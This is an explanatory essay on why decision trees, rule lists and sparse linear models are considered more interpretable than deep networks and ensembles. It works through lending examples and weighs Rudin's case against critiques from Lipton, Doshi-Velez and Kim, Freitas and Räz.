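# Why small, sparse, rule-based models are said to be more interpretable than deep networks and ensembles

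## The models and the criteria by which they are judged

Interpretability in machine learning is how far a person can understand how a model reaches its predictions. A model here is a procedure that a computer has fitted to past cases and that predicts something about a new one, such as whether a patient has a disease or a borrower will repay. Many researchers hold that some kinds of model are interpretable because of their form. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, found only a few such kinds recognised in the literature: decision trees, rules and linear models. Deep networks and large ensembles usually count as black boxes. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, use that term for a formula that is either too complicated for anyone to understand or a trade secret.

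Interpretability has no agreed definition. Lipton (2016) wrote in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the word had "no formal technical meaning", and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined. In practice, researchers who call a small tree interpretable usually point to its form: it has few parts, uses few features of the data, consists of if-then rules in a hierarchy, sorts cases into separate groups, and is a single tree rather than an ensemble.

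### How each model makes a prediction

All the models below can work on a table in which each row is a case and each column is a feature, such as age or income.

A decision tree is a sequence of questions about a case. Each answer determines the next question, until the case reaches a leaf, an end point that holds the prediction. A case's path is the set of questions and answers that takes it from the top of the tree to its leaf. Usually, each question compares a single feature with a threshold ("is income below 20,000?"), and the training procedure picks the feature and the threshold.

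A rule list is a series of if-then rules applied in order, and the first rule whose condition is met determines the prediction. As Rudin and colleagues point out, every rule list is a one-sided decision tree, and any decision tree can be rewritten as a rule list by turning each path into a rule. A rule set (called a decision set in some papers) has no order, so several of its rules may apply at once. If their predictions differ, the model needs a further step to choose one, such as a majority vote.

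A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write it as

y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

where the x's are the features, the k's are the weights and a₀ is a baseline. The sign of a weight gives the direction of a feature's influence and its magnitude gives the strength. For a yes-or-no prediction, the model compares the total with a cut-off.

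An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, usually decision trees. A random forest trains each tree on its own random resample of the data, then averages their predictions or takes a vote. Boosting trains the trees one after another, each on the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs.

A deep network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear step to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) lays out a tiny network so that people can work through it by hand. With inputs of −85 and −17, the first sum is −85 × −2.42, plus −17 × 0, plus a constant of 0.84, which makes 206.54. The third sum is −112.91, which becomes 0 because this network's non-linear step replaces negative numbers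 with zero. Two more rounds of the same arithmetic produce the answer "no".

### One lending policy in four forms

Suppose a lender refuses a loan if the applicant has any of four warning signs: a missed payment, high debt, a new account or unverified income. Each sign is either present or absent, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations.

As a decision tree, the policy has four yes-or-no questions, about missed payments, debt, the account and income, in that order. A yes to any question leads to its own leaf marked "refuse", and a no to all four leads to a fifth leaf marked "approve". Of the 16 kinds of applicant, eight stop at the first leaf, because half of all combinations include a missed payment. Four stop at the second leaf, two at the third and one at the fourth, which leaves one for approval.

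The same policy as a rule list:

1. If there is a missed payment, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debt is high, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if the account is new, refuse.
4. Otherwise, if income is unverified, refuse.
5. Otherwise, approve.

Removing the word "otherwise" from the refusals turns the list into a rule set. Each rule then applies on its own, so the lender refuses an applicant who meets any of the four and approves one who meets none. An applicant with all four signs meets all four rules at once. The policy can also be written as a linear model, in which each sign adds one point and the lender refuses anyone with one or more points. All four forms give the same answer for every applicant.

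### The criteria

Model size is a count of a model's parts, and researchers differ over which parts to count. The loan tree has five leaves and a depth of four, meaning that its longest path has four questions. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) notes that a tree's number of leaves equals the number of rules it can be turned into, while its depth is the maximum number of conditions behind any one prediction. The loan tree's five rules have one, two, three, four and four conditions, 14 in all. The rule list has only four, because "otherwise" replaces the rest. For rule lists, the 2018 survey by Guidotti and colleagues suggests that the average number of conditions checked per case may be a fairer measure. If the 16 kinds of applicant are equally common, that average is 30/16, or just under two.

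Size can also enter into the training itself. Rudin and colleagues describe methods that search for the tree f with the lowest value of

(average error of f) + C × (number of leaves of f)

where C is the price of a leaf. On the loan data, a tree with a single leaf that refuses everybody would be wrong about one kind of applicant in 16. The full tree makes no errors but has four more leaves, so it wins only if four leaves cost less than 1/16, which means a C below 1/64.

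Sparsity is the use of few features, or of few non-zero weights. Suppose the lender's application form has 30 entries. The loan tree uses four of them, and the linear version has four non-zero weights and 26 zeros. Usage of the term varies. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, use it for both the number of features and the number of parts, while Rudin and colleagues measure a tree's sparsity in leaves. The count also depends on whether it covers the whole model or a single prediction. *ConceptTree* (2026), a study of robot control, compares a tree with a sparse linear model by counting the concepts along each path of the tree and the non-zero weights in the whole linear model. For a loan applicant with a missed payment, that method gives a count of one feature for the tree and four for the linear model.

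In a hierarchy of if-then rules, each question applies only to the cases that earlier answers have sent to it. *Literati* (2026), which deals with a variant of the decision tree, describes such models as modular, meaning that a reader can interpret each subtree independently. In the loan tree, for example, everything below the debt question is a complete policy for applicants who have never missed a payment.

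A partition divides all possible cases into groups that do not overlap, with one prediction for each group. The loan tree partitions its cases into groups of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. A rule list also makes a partition, because its order decides which rule applies when a case matches more than one, but the rules of a rule set can overlap. A path in a tree can include conditions that its prediction does not need. For example, the path of an applicant whose only fault is unverified income also contains three answers of "no" that were not needed for the refusal.

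The last criterion is the use of one model instead of many. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) shows a single tree that predicts household income from survey answers. Four sentences, one for each leaf, explain all its predictions. An ensemble of 500 full boosted trees, each six questions deep, would take 32,000 sentences, because each tree has 2⁶ = 64 leaves.

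### How the criteria come apart

These criteria are distinct, though they are easy to conflate because small trees satisfy all of them. The linear version of the loan policy is sparse but has no if-then hierarchy. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of deep network behind language models, with all but about one in 1,000 of the weights set to zero in the sparsest cases. These models are much further from rules, since they are networks of weighted sums with no tree of questions.

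A tree can be very large even if it uses very few features. Upadhya and Cohen proved that for any number B there is a pattern on which an ordinary tree needs at least B more questions than the variant they propose. Their proof uses a single feature, with the correct label alternating from one interval to the next. For example, if a lender approved and refused applicants in alternate income bands, a tree would need 99 income thresholds and 100 leaves to represent 100 bands.

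The same problem can arise with only two features and a much more natural policy. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a boundary along the line y = x. In lending, that might be a policy of refusing anyone whose debt exceeds their income. A linear model needs two weights for this policy, +1 for debt and −1 for income. A tree that compares one feature at a time with a threshold can only divide the plane with horizontal and vertical lines, so it approximates the diagonal with a staircase, and a finer staircase needs more comparisons.

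The number of models is also separate from size. Four one-question trees, each adding a point if its own warning sign is present, form an ensemble that reproduces the loan policy exactly with eight leaves in total.

### Counting the steps behind one prediction

Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs to make one prediction. Each question in a tree takes three operations: fetching a value, checking whether the case has reached a leaf, and making the comparison. Their totals of 17 operations for a path of five questions and 32 for a path of ten fit a rule of three per question plus two at the leaf. By that rule, the loan tree takes five operations for an applicant with a missed payment and 14 on its longest paths.

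In the ensemble of 500 trees that Liu and colleagues describe, each prediction follows 500 paths of up to six questions each. That makes up to 3,000 questions, or 10,000 operations by the same count, before the ensemble adds up the 500 outputs. No single path explains the result, because each tree contributes only a small share of the sum.

The tiny network in the study by Slack and colleagues takes 18 multiplications, six for its first layer, nine for its second and three for the answer. Networks in current use are far larger. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a deep network for tabular data whose classification version has 53 million parameters, and lists credit scoring among the uses of such data. Using each parameter just once would take 53 million steps. The system also combines the outputs of several runs on differently transformed copies of the table, so it is both a deep network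 and an ensemble. According to Prior Labs, networks of this type have over the last year displaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks of small to medium size. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reviews and compares them for lending, so their contrast with a five-leaf tree is relevant to lenders.

### Kinds of explanation

A global explanation describes the whole model, and a local explanation describes one prediction. For the loan tree, the global explanation is the full set of questions and leaves. The local explanation for an applicant is their path through the tree, such as "no missed payment, but high debt, so refuse".

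Simulation means working out by oneself what a model will predict for a given case. Lipton's test is whether a person could take the input and the model's parameters and go through every calculation the prediction requires in a reasonable time. Lipton distinguishes two versions of the test, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. A full tree of depth ten has 1,023 questions, but a single prediction uses only ten of them, so a person might easily simulate single predictions without understanding the whole tree. Slack and colleagues add a "what if" task, in which a person has to say how a small change to the case would alter the prediction. In the loan tree, for example, an applicant with a missed payment and high debt would still be refused after paying off the debt, because the missed payment leads to a refusal at the first question.

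For the models in the loan example, the explanation is the model itself or part of it. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. Lipton's examples include text generated by a second model, a picture of what a network has learned, a list of similar past cases, and a simple model that approximates the complicated one near a single case.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, one of the best-known post-hoc methods for tabular data. SHAP gives each feature an importance value for a particular prediction. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it jointly. For example, an applicant with a missed payment and high debt can be compared with one who has no warning signs, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. The two signs are added to the, second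 applicant one at a time. Whichever sign comes first turns the approval into a refusal, a change of 1, and the other changes nothing. Each sign comes first in half of the possible orders, so each receives a value of ½. The two features on which the applicants do not differ receive 0.

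## The case that small, sparse, rule-based models are interpretable by construction

The best-known case for small rule-based models comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her co-authors. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should stop attaching post-hoc explanations to black boxes and use models that people can read. On this view, a model is interpretable because its designers restricted its form before training it. The model itself is the explanation, so the explanation matches what the computer calculates.

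Rudin and colleagues later set out five principles. An interpretable model satisfies field-specific constraints that make it easier to understand. It lets users decide whether to trust it. Developers should not assume that interpretability reduces accuracy, and they should expect to revise their measure of interpretability during a project. For high-stakes decisions, they should use an interpretable model if possible, rather than an explained black box.

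Morgan and Sonquist published the first algorithm for fitting a decision tree to data in 1963, and engineers wrote if-then rules by hand for expert systems in the 1970s. CART (1984) and C4.5 (1993), which became the standard methods, build trees greedily. They pick the question that looks best at each point and never go back to correct a bad choice, although they prune the tree at the end. Rudin objects that such methods may use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. The position therefore favours only trees and rules deliberately made as small as the required accuracy allows.

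### A reason for each criterion

Rudin argues that small, sparse models are easier to interpret because people can handle at most 7 ± 2 "cognitive entities" at once, so people can see how a model's features work together only if it has few parts.

The number comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), a psychology article about how well people identify stimuli, not how they read rules. It reviewed experiments in which people heard, saw or tasted one stimulus at a time and had to identify it from a known set. In one experiment, listeners gave each tone a number. They never confused two or three tones, but they often made mistakes with five or more. No matter how many tones the experimenter used, listeners could reliably sort them into only about six classes. The limit was about five for loudness, four for saltiness, and 10 to 15 for the position of a pointer on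 a line. The average across all such measures was about 6.5 categories.

Miller restricted this result to stimuli that vary in a single respect. People can identify hundreds of faces and thousands of words, which vary in many respects, as loan applicants do. Miller also discussed a separate limit of about seven digits on immediate memory. This limit is more relevant to reading rules, but Miller added that people stretch it by grouping items into chunks. At the end of the article, he suspects that all these sevens are "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Cowan argues in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* that the article's joking tone may have delayed research on such limits for 40 years. Rudin cites Miller's article alongside a later one by Cowan, which has the number four in its title.

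Miller's article gives no reason to set a limit of seven leaves or seven features. A reader can also look back at a printed tree, and so needs to remember only the conditions in use at that moment. Still, four conditions are probably easier to take in together than 40.

A model with fewer inputs also leaves fewer chances for data-entry errors. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin points out that if typists get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all forms will contain an error. If the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 5% for a model with five inputs. Sparsity also makes it easier to work out how changing one input would alter the prediction.

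If-then rules are said to be interpretable because people already give reasons in this form. Rudin wants models that look as if a person had written them, and gives the example of a rule list that the CORELS algorithm fitted to records from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. According to Rudin, it is as accurate as COMPAS. A judge who reads the list can see at once that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores this too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that. Rule lists resemble the way people write down a policy, which may differ from the way they reach a judgement.

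When a model is hierarchical, a reader can follow a single decision without reading most of the model. Rudin and colleagues imagine a hospital that assigns treatments with a decision tree, where each path is a series of questions to ask the patient. A doctor can ignore every question that is not on the patient's path.

Each leaf of the hospital's tree can hold a different treatment, and exactly one leaf applies to each patient because the leaves form a partition. With overlapping rules, two treatments might apply, and the doctor would need to know how the model settles the conflict. But overlap does no harm if every rule leads to the same outcome. Rudin describes a lender's rule set with hundreds of rules, each of them enough for a refusal. The lender needs to show a refused applicant only one rule, such as "at least four bad past trades", which is a complete reason regardless of what else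 is in the file. Refusals can therefore have very short explanations even when the model is very large. To explain an approval, the lender would have to show that none of the hundreds of rules applied, but Rudin's example assumes that nobody needs a reason for an approval.

The argument for a single decision tree is that one leaf gives the whole prediction, so the reader has no votes to weigh. In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues (2019) class both forests and neural networks as black boxes because their complex structure makes their behaviour hard to understand, even for experts.

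### The argument from faithfulness

Rudin's main argument is about whether an explanation is true of the model. It has five steps:

1. A post-hoc explanation, in its most common form, is a second model that imitates the first.
2. If the second model were completely faithful to the first, it would equal the first, and nobody would need the original.
3. So if the black box is still necessary, the explanation must be wrong about it in some cases.
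4. Users cannot tell which cases those are. If the second model agrees with the first 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and any given one might be among them.
5. A small tree needs no second model. The path that a person reads is the calculation that the computer performed.

A second model that accurately predicts a first model's outputs may still be misleading about the reasons for them. In US criminal records, race correlates with age and criminal history, so a second model could predict COMPAS scores fairly well from race even if COMPAS made no use of it. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. The COMPAS formula is secret, so Rudin claims only that COMPAS may well not depend on race beyond race's correlations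 with age and criminal history.

The argument's claim that a perfect imitation would equal the original is weak. Two models can give the same answer for every case but calculate it differently, as the tree and linear versions of the loan policy do. A tree that matched a network on every possible case would make the network redundant, but it would not show how the network works.

A more serious reply is that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Suppose a network refuses a loan, and an engineer proves that it would refuse anyone with a missed payment and high debt, whatever else was on the form. That statement is true, yet nobody could rebuild the network from it. The same goes for "with $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified". Rudin objects to explanations of this second kind, but not mainly on the grounds that they are false. The smallest change on paper may not be the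 easiest for the applicant, who might find it easier to earn more than to owe less, and the lender does not know which would be easier.

Rudin concedes that many post-hoc methods produce useful summary statistics of a model's predictions, but proposes calling them "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Even an accurate summary can contain too little information to be useful. In one of Rudin's examples, heat maps of the regions that influenced an image network's output looked almost the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

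The claim that explanations must be wrong therefore holds for explanations that imitate a whole model. Compared with explanations that are true but partial, a small tree has the advantage of being complete, because the path to a prediction shows every step the model took to reach it. But the path explains only the model's prediction, so a tree that predicts arrests from age doesn't show what causes crime.

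### A price for each leaf

To train a model that meets these criteria, a designer has to turn them into numbers. Rudin uses the penalty for size introduced earlier and writes the price of a leaf as λ:

error + λ × number of leaves

At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past loans and two candidate trees:

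| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 4 | 9 |
| Loans predicted wrongly | 120 | 80 |
| Score at λ = 0.005 | 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14 | 0.08 + 0.045 = 0.125 |
| Score at λ = 0.01 | 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16 | 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17 |

The larger tree, B, has the better score at the lower penalty, and the smaller tree has the better score at the higher one. Tree B's five extra leaves let it correctly classify 40 more loans, an average of eight per leaf, so the two trees score equally at λ = 0.008. A designer can set λ by testing different values on data held back from training, or by deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller tree.

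A decision tree can be both larger and less accurate than another tree built from the same data. On a classic test dataset called Monk 2, Rudin and colleagues compare a 16-leaf tree from CART with a nine-leaf tree from a newer algorithm, GOSDT. The smaller tree correctly classifies 81.07% of the training cases, against 75.74% for the larger one, and 73.15% of new cases, against 69.44%. CART produced the larger tree because its greedy search missed the better one.

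### How GOSDT finds the best tree

Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) introduced GOSDT in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* to find the tree with the lowest score and prove that no other tree has a lower one. The problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every instance quickly. Checking all trees one by one is impractical for most datasets.

GOSDT first turns each numerical feature into yes-or-no questions, with a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbouring values in the data. It then breaks the problem into smaller ones, because the best tree that starts with a given question combines the best trees for the two groups of cases that the question creates. The lowest score for a set of cases is therefore the lower of two values: the score of a single leaf, and the smallest sum, over all possible questions, of the lowest scores for the two groups.

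This search can reach the same group many times. Applicants with a missed payment and high debt, for example, are the same people whichever question comes first. GOSDT identifies a group by its cases rather than by the questions that led to it, so it solves each group once and reuses the answer.

For every group, GOSDT keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best possible score. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 borrowers defaulted and λ is 0.01. A single leaf that predicts repayment for everyone scores 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.31, so the best tree cannot score higher than that. The lower bound comes from borrowers with identical recorded features but different outcomes. No tree can separate them, so in each such set every tree makes at least as many errors as there are borrowers with the less common outcome. If those borrowers total 20 across all sets, no tree can score below 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03.

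These limits allow GOSDT to rule out whole families of trees without building them. If a tree that begins with missed payments scores 0.16, and no tree that begins with account age can score below 0.18, GOSDT stops considering trees that begin with account age. As it solves more of the smaller groups, the lower limits rise and the upper limits fall. The search ends when the two limits meet for the full dataset. A user who stops it early still learns how far the current tree's score could be from the best possible score.

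The proof of optimality covers only the training data and the chosen λ. It guarantees nothing about new cases and cannot show that a person will understand the result. In 2021 Rudin and colleagues wrote that such methods could handle thousands of cases with tens of yes-or-no features in about 10 minutes. Shortcuts can invalidate the guarantee. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which a common method of reducing the number of thresholds lowers the best possible accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

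*Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) uses guesses from an ensemble to speed up GOSDT. In a test on COMPAS data and on credit data from the scoring company FICO, the ensemble consisted of 40 boosted one-question trees. With these guesses, GOSDT was generally faster than a commercial program for optimal trees and about as accurate on new cases. The ensemble is a black box, but users have to read only the interpretable tree it helped to find.

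### The cost of reading a model piece by piece

The penalty on leaves cannot distinguish between two trees of the same size and accuracy, even if one is easier to follow. Bertsimas and colleagues tried to measure that difference with what they call an interpretable path. This is a path through successive versions of a model, unlike the path of a case through a tree. It starts from the simplest version, such as a tree with no questions, and each step makes one small change, such as adding a question. The measure adds up the errors of all the versions along the way:

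loss = γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γᴷcₖ

Here c₁ is the error after the first step, cₖ is the error of the finished model after K steps, and γ sets the weight of later steps relative to earlier ones. If several paths lead to the same model, the lowest-loss path counts.

Their example uses 50 iris flowers of two species. Two trees each have three questions and misclassify two flowers. The first tree makes seven errors after one question, four after two and two when complete, for a total loss of 13 with γ = 1. The second makes four, three and two, for a loss of nine, the lowest of any tree up to two questions deep that misclassifies two flowers. A reader who stops after the first question of the second tree already has a fairly good rule.

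A linear model shows the problem more clearly. The best formula for estimating a child's age in the toy data is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, with both features rescaled, and its mean squared error is 0.25. It has only two coefficients, as few as a two-feature model can have. But a reader who starts with the weight term sees a model that predicts heavier children are younger. That term alone has an error of 4.74, worse than the 2.04 of a model with no features. The height term alone has an error of 1.13.

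When γ is very large, the measure favours models with the fewest steps, so it becomes a count of questions or non-zero weights. When γ is close to zero, it favours models whose first steps are as accurate as possible, as greedy methods do. This conflicts with the search for the best finished model. In the age example, the greedy choice has an error of only 0.42 after one step, but its error after two steps is 0.39, well above the optimal 0.25. CART picks the best first question, which is a fault by GOSDT's standard but may suit a reader who starts at the top. However, the loss is calculated entirely from prediction errors, so only experiments on people could show whether a lower value makes a model easier to read.

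### Limits that its defenders accept

Rudin holds that interpretability has no single definition because it depends on the domain. Sparsity is useful for tables whose features mean something on their own, but it makes little sense for photographs, since a model that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. Rudin's group has instead built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, because experts explain such judgements by pointing to parts of the image. Rudin and colleagues also say that low-stakes uses such as advertising probably don't need an interpretable model.

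Even for tabular data, they write, a sparser model is not always more interpretable. They cite Elomaa and Freitas, who held that people resist representations that are too simple for a complex relation. In lending, they suggest, a designer might prefer several small models, such as one for length of credit and another for past defaults, whose results feed into a larger one. The preference for a single model is therefore not absolute either.

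The data often allow many trees of about the same accuracy, which together form a Rashomon set. A small change in the data can then make an algorithm produce a completely different tree, and critics complain that this gives no guidance on which one to choose. Rudin sees this as an advantage, because an expert can pick the tree that is easiest to understand. On this view, a person makes the final judgement about interpretability after the formula has narrowed the choice of trees.

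### What newer designs keep and what they change

Upadhya and Cohen's shape-function trees keep the hierarchy and partition of an ordinary decision tree but allow more complicated questions. Each question applies a curve to a feature, rather than comparing it with one threshold, and sends the case left where the curve is at or below zero and right where it is above. Readers can view the curve as a plot. On a toy dataset, two such questions replace six ordinary ones. Upadhya and Cohen argue that repeated questions about the same feature make its effect hard to grasp. They defend their design on the grounds that readers can interpret its parts separately, trace a prediction by hand, and do both with few parts.

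They also limit each question to at most three branches and two features, because a heat map can display two features and people find it hard to reason about questions that combine many. But the number of questions can fall much faster than the effort of reading them. In the lending policy with alternating income bands, a single curve could replace all 99 thresholds, but it would cross zero 99 times, and the reader would still face 100 bands.

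In *Falling Trees* (2026), Babbar, Boner and colleagues, including Rudin, changed the order of the questions instead. Their design extends falling rule lists, in which the predicted risk drops from each rule to the next. In a falling tree, the leaves that branch off any path must have lower and lower risk further down. In one of their examples, which predicts deaths in intensive care, this ordering is meant to let the patients in greatest danger reach a leaf after few questions, while those at lower risk may need more.

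Babbar and colleagues add to the error a penalty μ for each question whose two answers both lead to further questions, rather than a penalty for each leaf. A full tree of depth three has seven questions, three of them of this kind, so at μ = 0.01 its penalty is 0.03. A one-sided tree with seven questions has a penalty of zero. Both trees have eight leaves, so GOSDT would give them the same penalty. To stop one-sided trees from growing very long, Babbar and colleagues cap the depth and require a minimum share of the cases in each leaf.

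In tests on clinical and public datasets, falling trees predicted at least as well as falling rule lists and other interpretable models, often with fewer questions for high-risk cases. The training algorithm returns every falling tree whose score is within a chosen margin of the best, so doctors can compare several and reject those that make no clinical sense.

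## The case that a model's form does not settle whether people understand it

Limits on leaves, depth or features describe a model, but interpretability also involves a person who reads the model for some purpose. Critics argue that the right form does not guarantee that this person will understand the model. Lipton complained in 2016 that many papers assume without argument that a model is interpretable, so their claims may have a "quasi-scientific character".

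### The whole model, its parts and its training

Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency, and a model can have one without the others. A person might understand the whole model well enough to simulate it, understand each input, weight and calculation in it, or understand the method that trained it.

People can disagree about how long a simulation may reasonably take. But Lipton argues that human capacity is so limited that their answers can differ by only a few orders of magnitude, and that any kind of model eventually becomes too large to simulate. Lipton concludes that linear models, rules and trees are not interpretable in themselves. A deep tree, an unwieldy rule list or a linear model with very many features can be less transparent than a compact network. For example, a linear model with 400 non-zero weights requires 400 multiplications per prediction, compared with 18 for the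 tiny network in the study by Slack and colleagues.

*Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) similarly notes that a very simple support vector machine may be easier to interpret than a very complex tree. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest cases. Such comparisons between a small black box and a large tree refute the idea that the type of model settles how interpretable it is, but they do little to challenge Rudin's position, which favours only small trees.

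Another test is whether people can understand each part of a model. Each question in a tree might correspond to a plain description, such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The tiny network does badly on this test because the sums in its layers correspond to nothing a person could name. Lipton points out that trees and linear models also fail it if their features are anonymous or heavily processed.

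Even a weight on a familiar feature can mislead. In Lipton's example, the link between flu and vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Suppose that 80 of 100 old people and 20 of 100 young people have had the vaccine. Among the old, 30% of the vaccinated and 40% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, the figures are 5% and 10%. Vaccinated people catch flu less often in both groups, but more often when the groups are combined, with 25 cases among the 100 vaccinated and 16 among the 100 unvaccinated. A linear model without age would therefore give vaccination a positive weight, and a reader might conclude that vaccines cause flu.

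Training a linear model can be proven to reach a unique solution, even on new data. Deep learning has no such guarantee. Among tree methods, GOSDT comes with a proof and CART does not, though the two might produce trees that look alike.

Choosing between a linear model and a deep network often means giving up one kind of transparency for another. Networks usually work on raw or lightly processed features, which mean something to a reader. To match a network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily processed features. Lipton and colleagues found this with hospital records, where linear models came close to a network's performance only with such features. Lipton advises anyone who calls a model interpretable to say which definition they mean and show that the model meets it.

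### Tests on people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, criticised the common practice of declaring a class of models interpretable, such as rule lists or sparse linear models, and then presenting an algorithm that finds better models within that class. They think such judgements are reasonable as first impressions but rest on "you'll know it when you see it". These judgements cannot establish whether all the models in a class are equally interpretable, or how a model that uses few features compares in interpretability with one that uses few example cases.

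They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and propose three kinds of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded:** experts do their real work with the model, such as doctors making diagnoses. The experimenter measures the result, for example how many errors the doctors catch, and compares it with the help they get from explanations by other people.
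- **Human-grounded:** ordinary people do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given case, or say what would have to change for the output to be different.
- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part, and the researcher measures a stand-in such as the number of leaves.

The proof that GOSDT has found the best tree relies on a stand-in for interpretability instead of tests on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept such work only if someone has already shown, in experiments on people, that the stand-in is a good one.

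Few researchers appear to have tested their methods on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in a large database. Only 253 used phrases such as "user evaluation" in their titles or abstracts, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) reported a study with people. In some of the others, researchers said that their method was explainable by design and so needed no experiment.

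The 0.7% figure is probably too low. The search would have missed a paper that described its "participants" without using one of the chosen phrases. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested a method on users, but reply that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. They also found that many of the tests were weak. In some, researchers asked people little more than whether they thought a method was explainable. The search covered all of explainable AI, so it does not give a separate rate for trees and rules.

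### What a count of leaves leaves out

*Comprehensible Classification Models*, a 2014 position paper by the University of Kent computer scientist Alex Freitas, discusses the drawbacks of using size as the only measure of comprehensibility. Size is a syntactic measure that counts the conditions in a model and ignores their content. For example, two decision trees for loan applications might have three leaves each. Both refuse anyone with a missed payment, but of the remaining applicants, one refuses those with high debt and the other refuses those with low debt. A loan officer would find the second tree baffling, even though it is the same size as the first.

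Freitas suggests monotonicity constraints as a partial remedy. These force a prediction to move in only one direction as a feature increases, so that more debt could never help an applicant. Freitas also held that people resist overly simple models. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly expect some experts to prefer a larger model that confirms facts they already know to a smaller, more opaque one.

In *On Cognitive Preferences* (2018), Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim questioned the conventional view that simpler rules are more interpretable. They focused on plausibility, roughly how likely a user is to accept a model as an explanation of a prediction. A longer rule may be more plausible if its extra conditions give a reader more reasons to believe it.

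But people can accept an explanation without understanding the model. A doctor might accept a long rule because it sounds like a textbook, yet be unable to say what the model would predict for the next patient. Lipton warns that optimising explanations to satisfy subjective demands may produce ones that are plausible but misleading. The argument from plausibility is therefore much stronger against using size to measure what users will accept than against using it to measure what they can simulate. Evidence on simulation was slow to arrive. Pazzani wrote in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, and researchers were still repeating the complaint in 2011.

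### Why trees and linear models have no common scale

Tim Räz, a philosopher at the University of Bern, asks in *ML interpretability* (2024) what the models that nearly everyone calls interpretable have in common. He considers only whether a person can grasp how a trained model's output depends on its inputs, and sets aside whether the model is right about the world and how the computer carries out the calculation.

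People understand a linear model through its formula. Suppose a lender estimates the loss on a loan as 0.2 × debt − 0.1 × income. An extra $1,000 of debt adds $200 to the estimate for every applicant, so a reader who knows the effect for one applicant knows it for all of them. A reader can't make that inference with a tree, because raising one applicant's debt from $19,000 to $21,000 might cross a threshold and change the prediction, while the same increase might do nothing for an applicant on another path. To understand a tree, a reader has to start with how it divides all applicants into groups and then look up the prediction for each group.

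Räz could find no mathematical property that explains why linear models and decision trees are both considered interpretable. A linear model's output changes smoothly, while a tree's jumps. For continuous features, the only functions both can represent are those that give every input the same prediction.

Räz uses these and two more general models to identify four dimensions of interpretability: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how irregular the effect of a single feature can be, and how far the effect of one feature depends on others. There is no fixed way to weigh one dimension against another. A generalised additive model uses a separate curve for each feature and adds the results, so the curves can be complicated but the features never interact. MARS builds its formula by multiplying and adding simple bent lines, so features can interact but each piece stays simple. Even a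 small tree can contain interactions among several features, yet people seem to cope because each interaction is a series of yes-or-no answers.

Räz rejects Lipton's view that interpretability is ill-defined. Mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods, but they can still check each proof. Some comparisons are also easy. Deep networks usually have many inputs, many parameters, irregular effects and complicated interactions, so they score poorly on all four dimensions, and a small tree is more interpretable however one weighs the four. Whether a small tree is more interpretable than a sparse linear model depends on the weights. The argument therefore counts against ranking all models by a single number, but it supports the usual judgement about deep networks.

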